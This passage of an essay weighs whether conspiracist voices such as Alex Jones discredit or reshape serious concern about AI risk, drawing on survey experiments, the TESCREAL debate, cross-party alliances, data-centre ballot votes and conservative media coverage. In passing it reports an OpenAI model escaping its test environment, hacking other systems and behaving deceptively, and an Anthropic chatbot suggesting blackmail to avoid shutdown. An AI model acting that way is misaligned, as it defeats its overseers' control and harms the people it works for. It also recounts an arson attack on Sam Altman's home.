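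One result did suggest that existential warnings distract people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. They tested the effect again with 4,800 new participants and found no significant difference, with the estimate slightly in the opposite direction. So if a few alarming headlines do make people care less about present harms, the effect is probably small. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded an outcome they labelled "conspiracies", which might have been informative about Jones's audience, but they don't report a result for it in their article.

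O'Sullivan is concerned mainly with what governments and funders do, more than with readers' worries, and showing headlines to survey participants can't settle that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

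In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at some of the institutional evidence for the argument that talk of AI doom distracts from present harms. They divided the argument into four effects that doom talk is said to have: more hype and investment, executives who dominate policy debates, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for it. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether doom talk caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about AI. They also noted that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually minimised the risks of their products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed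 bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what would be expected if doom talk were distracting politicians from present harms.

Risto Uuk and his co-authors concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs are possible, since a regulator who spends money on removing bias from training data can't spend it on something else. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The paper also gives few policy examples, all from 2024 or earlier.

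O'Sullivan's examples also have problems. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models, but President Trump had revoked the order almost a year before the essay came out. Britain's AI Security Institute is a better example because the government did set up a well-funded body to study extreme risks. But those risks are getting harder to call hypothetical after what Claude Mythos 5 did in the institute's own tests.

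### TESCREAL

The hardest case is a theory with almost the same villains as Jones's. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a Truthdig series on modern eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Truthdig later hosted them both for *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an early, exuberant form of transhumanism, and cosmists look forward to minds that spread through space and re-engineer it. Rationalism here means the community that formed around the blog LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live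 in the far future.

In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these beliefs drive much of the race to build AGI, and that the values behind them come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Part of the evidence is that the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Jaiswal explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) that later transhumanists mostly rejected state control in favour of genetic technology and parental choice, which Gebru and Torres regard as a second wave of eugenics. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for instance, discusses selecting embryos for intelligence.

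The rest of the evidence is about people and money. Several of the letters share signatories, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. O'Sullivan describes part of the same network, in which donors who identify with effective altruism paid for a good deal of AI safety research, and the movement encourages its members to take jobs in government and at the leading AI companies.

Jones also attacks rich transhumanists who want to live forever, and Ray Kurzweil, whom he named on Bannon's programme, is probably the best-known singularitarian alive. But Gebru and Torres work from published books, recorded affiliations and funding that others can look up, and their argument doesn't require a secret plan. A guide to the paper by Globaia notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies, which does not fit the idea of a plot. Gebru and Torres also propose a different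 remedy from Jones's. They want researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh nevertheless called this style of argument conspiracist in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University, according to *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), a Bungacast podcast episode on which they discussed the acronym. They say critics have tied several distinct philosophies into one toxic bundle and imagined a cabal of Silicon Valley elites promoting it. They think the left should develop its own futurism instead. Hughes is a prominent transhumanist, so he is partly defending himself.

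The accusation goes too far, because the overlaps are real and pointing them out isn't the same as alleging a plot. But Hughes and Sennesh have found a weakness, since Huxley's membership of a eugenics society is very little evidence of what an engineer at OpenAI wants today. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants the world to stop building more powerful AI, and people who want it as soon as possible. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that both camps take AGI far too seriously, but then the shared ideology can't by itself explain why companies are racing to build it. Competition and money explain much of that race. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all.

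Gebru and Torres also write that the movement uses the language of safety to evade accountability. Like O'Sullivan, they infer a motive from an effect. A reader looking for a conspiracy theory could easily draw one from their paper, though the paper itself isn't one.

### A plot behind the protests

AI's supporters make claims about hidden enemies too. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, said that China was fuelling protests against data centres. Fox later apologised for the lack of evidence. O'Leary has promoted a vast data centre project in Alberta, so it would suit him if the opposition came from China rather than from local residents.

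The claim could have been true, since foreign governments do run influence campaigns. Evidence of payments to organisers or networks of fake accounts would have supported it. Without such evidence, O'Leary was casting people with ordinary motives as instruments of somebody else's plan, as Jones does when he blames globalists. The claim also let O'Leary avoid discussing electricity bills, noise and water.

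## Whether the overlap discredits serious concern or changes it

Kevin O'Leary tried to discredit opponents of data centres by linking them to an unpopular backer. Jones could do similar damage without anyone inventing a link, because he does oppose data centres. A claim is discredited in this sense when it loses credibility because of who else makes it. The argument that Jones discredits AI warnings this way is that people judge a claim partly by who makes it and associate AI warnings with people like Jones, so voters and officials discount the warnings, even from researchers who have evidence. The argument fails if any of these steps is wrong.

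Another worry is that conspiracist claims, or the people who hold them, could become part of a mainstream cause, even if Jones never put anyone off it.

### Labels and messengers

Philosophers and political scientists have often assumed that calling something a conspiracy theory makes people believe it less. The psychologist Michael Wood expected to confirm this in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016) but couldn't. In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely various claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some claims were general suspicions, for instance that the government secretly carries out terrorism on its own soil, and others were things the US government had done, such as mind-control experiments on citizens. Some participants saw the claims labelled "ideas", and the rest saw them labelled "conspiracy theories". The suspicions averaged 2.46 under either label. The real events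 scored slightly higher as conspiracy theories, 3.34 against 3.23, but the difference could easily be chance.

People might already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal. He showed 802 Americans a fake news story in which Canada's governing Conservatives denied spending public money on their election campaign. On a seven-point scale, readers' average endorsement of the accusations was 4.89 when the headline mentioned "corruption allegations" and 4.81 when it mentioned "conspiracy theories". The difference was again not significant, although the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

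Wood tested the effect of labelling a claim a conspiracy theory, though, whereas the discrediting argument is about who makes the claim. He pointed out that films make heroes of people who fight conspiracies but show conspiracy theorists as unbalanced, so the label might hurt a speaker more than a theory. His participants also answered anonymously, whereas a senator's aide who repeats something Jones says has to worry about what colleagues will think. Karen Douglas of the University of Kent and her team later ran four studies, described by PsyPost, of the reverse idea, that people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe. If so, better evidence would protect AI warnings more than avoiding association with people like Jones would.

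None of this research concerned AI. The nearest thing to a test of messengers on AI is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to record their reactions moment by moment. In July 2026, groups of conservatives and liberals heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as far-fetched.

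So messengers probably do matter, but an incident persuaded conservatives where three famous executives had failed. The evidence comes from focus groups, and Engagious gave no scores and changed other parts of the script between rounds. None of the participants heard the warning from a conspiracist. No experiment seems to have given some people a warning from a computer scientist and others the same words from Jones.

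### What people associate with AI warnings

People are more likely to think of films when they hear that AI is dangerous, and there is little sign that they think of Jones. Participants in the August groups brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, although the script had already mentioned Hollywood. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative site The Patriot Post, raises the same comparison at the top and says that "we are not living in the plot of The Terminator".

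People who follow the politics of AI are more likely to associate AI safety with rich insiders than with Jones. A former Biden official, quoted in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists just to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil". David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. His phrase sounds a little conspiracist, but wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety. Anyone who wants to discredit AI safety could do so more effectively by pointing to its wealthy backers than to Jones's broadcasts.

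*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people thought less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI research was causing unintended consequences. But views of AI scientists depended less on politics than views of climate scientists did, which would be surprising if figures like Jones had already tied the subject to one political camp. A low opinion of the people who build AI might make warnings about it more believable. The panel ended before the fights of 2026, so opinion may have split since.

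### Radical flanks and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could make moderates look unreasonable by association or reasonable by comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. Everyone then read the same description of a separate, moderate group.

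Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had just read about the radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about peaceful ones. In a similar experiment with 1,656 people about climate groups, the corresponding averages were 73.2 and 69.3 out of 100. An extreme aim, as opposed to extreme tactics, had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment.

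Simpson and colleagues did not test AI either, and Jones fits their design badly. He doesn't belong to the AI safety movement, and he differs from it much more in what he believes than in how he protests. If the findings carry over at all, they suggest he neither harms nor helps the moderates much. Even that calls for caution, because participants read about the groups in quick succession, which probably encouraged them to contrast the two. Simpson and colleagues also warned that opponents might reverse the effect by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are really one group.

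An attack on 10 April 2026 gave the AI industry an opportunity to try this. In the early hours, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that he had written online about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack". PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had already condemned violence after an activist's alleged threat sent OpenAI's offices into lockdown, an episode covered in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. The reports on Moreno-Gama do not connect him with Jones.

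Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told the San Francisco Standard that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. He blamed "doomers", who he said have a very dark view of humanity. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives had been the doomers when it suited them. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world".

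Lehane has a point about language, because someone who believes that a company is about to kill everybody may decide that arson is justified. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, barely two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording. But a warning can inspire a crime and still be true, and Lehane was criticising the movement for a prediction his own boss had made. This kind of violence probably threatens the movement's reputation much more than Jones does, because the suspect had taken part in a campaign group's discussions and Jones, as far as anyone has reported, has not.

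### Whether voters and officials discount the warnings

Voters seem to discount warnings of extinction more than other warnings about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most power to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers mostly blame the subject rather than the speaker, for reasons that would hold even if Jones had never mentioned AI: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles a takeover by machines.

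People can discount a risk without dismissing it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely US voters backed human oversight of AI systems. The institute campaigns for such oversight and had people choose between pairs of opposing statements, so the exact share depends a good deal on how those statements were worded.

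Officials in Washington have argued about competitiveness and national security, with no sign that Jones influenced the debate. President Trump delayed his June 2026 executive order on early access to new models because he feared it would hold American companies back. Sacks reportedly opposed regulation, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, pushed for tighter barriers to models like Anthropic's Mythos. Media Matters notes that ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. So the government was acting on fears about AI within weeks of Jones's angriest broadcasts on the subject.

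The local votes of 3 November 2026 are even harder to reconcile with the argument that the overlap discredits serious concern. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Jones had spent part of the spring denouncing data centres, which evidently didn't stop voters from opposing them. But opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, which residents can judge for themselves. A speaker's reputation may matter more when the warning is about losing control of AI, because most people can't check that claim.

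### The alliances

The evidence for absorption is stronger, though the people joining are mostly not Jones's kind of conspiracist. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. The signers included Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Reuters. Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and an adviser to the Pope also signed, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

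*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Bengio and Bannon signed again, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, more than 900 other people and 313 organisations. The topics of its 34 principles include human control, concentrated power and corporate accountability, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). In May, more than 60 Trump allies, Bannon among them, sent an open letter urging the government to test AI models for security and approve them.

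Neither the organisers' announcements nor the press reports name Jones as a signer of any of the three. The full lists are long, but reporters who named Bannon would very likely have named Jones too, so he probably didn't sign. The declaration does share Jones's theme of replacement. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people and says that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself." But the signers were objecting to something people advocate openly, and their objection doesn't depend on a hidden plan.

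Supporters of these alliances want more people behind the cause. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper notes that such allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues in Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins forces with organised groups of voters. Trippenbach and colleagues say that people who are badly off tend to distrust institutions, and suggest they see AI as part of a system that isn't working for them. If Klein is right about neglected subjects, a movement that ignores these people leaves them for someone like Jones to win over.

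Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, sought allies on the right. He reasoned that Republicans controlled the government, while most campaigners for AI safety leaned left and were neglecting them. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, whose audience included Trump administration staff. He began with the standard argument that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human interests, but spent most of the talk arguing that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate, and he called the industry "aggressively globalist".

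Miller used Jones's word, but he applied it to companies whose aims he thinks are public. His talk set ordinary people against a self-serving elite, which makes it populist but not conspiracist. He did move towards Jones on one premise. At the same conference he told a Palantir executive that the AI industry wants mass unemployment, which treats a by-product of cost-cutting as a goal. Miller also asked for treaties, an awkward request for an audience wary of world government, though perhaps less awkward than it sounds. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups worried that China would ignore limits the United States set for itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

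Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all. He told Transformer that demands that rally a crowd, such as a halt to data centres, don't always make good policy, and he expects them to push extinction risk aside. He also thinks a clumsy campaign could ruin the movement's main strengths, which are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. On this view, the movement could discredit itself even if Jones were not involved.

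Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the story about Pentagon nanotech also had a real source, an army lecture.

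McCoy answers Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever takes part will shape the result. He is probably right, but the people who take part may not want the same law.

### Glenn Beck and data centres

Beck signed the superintelligence statement, and The Philadelphia Inquirer lists him among the public figures who endorsed the later declaration. Yet on 5 June 2026 he told his audience, "If you are just against the data centers, I can't help you." According to Media Matters, he asked anyone who disliked the idea of a data centre in their county how they would feel about their grandchildren living "under the thumb of an all-powerful AI that comes from China".

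These positions don't strictly contradict each other. Someone can want data centres for ordinary AI and still want a ban on superintelligence, just as a town can reject a data centre over its water use without considering superintelligence. But developers need enormous data centres to train the most powerful models, so a country that builds them to stay ahead of an all-powerful Chinese AI has joined the race that the statement's signers wanted to stop. Beck could resolve this with an agreement that also binds China, but that would bring back the conflict over international remedies. Organisers have a more immediate problem, because a campaign against data centres would lose Beck, while one that mentioned only superintelligence might not interest many of the people who voted in November.

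### How conservative outlets report the argument

If alliances like these are spreading the serious case, conservative outlets should be reporting the technical argument accurately. In September 2026 they had warnings from inside the industry to report. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*).

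*Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (Moran, 2026), published on 17 September by the conservative site PJ Media, lists "instrumental convergence" among its keywords. This is the technical name for the resource-seeking argument behind fears of losing control of AI. The term's appearance on PJ Media is notable, but a keyword is weak evidence that readers learned the argument. The headline also misleads them, because the argument doesn't require AI to want anyone dead.

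Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, accurately quoted the superintelligence statement's call for a ban, including both conditions for lifting it, and named signers from across politics. However, according to Tesfaye (2026), in *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI*, the Fox News hosts Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain were pushing back against anger over AI by late September, as data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. Conservatives who worry about AI are therefore hearing reassurance from hosts with far larger audiences than Jones has.
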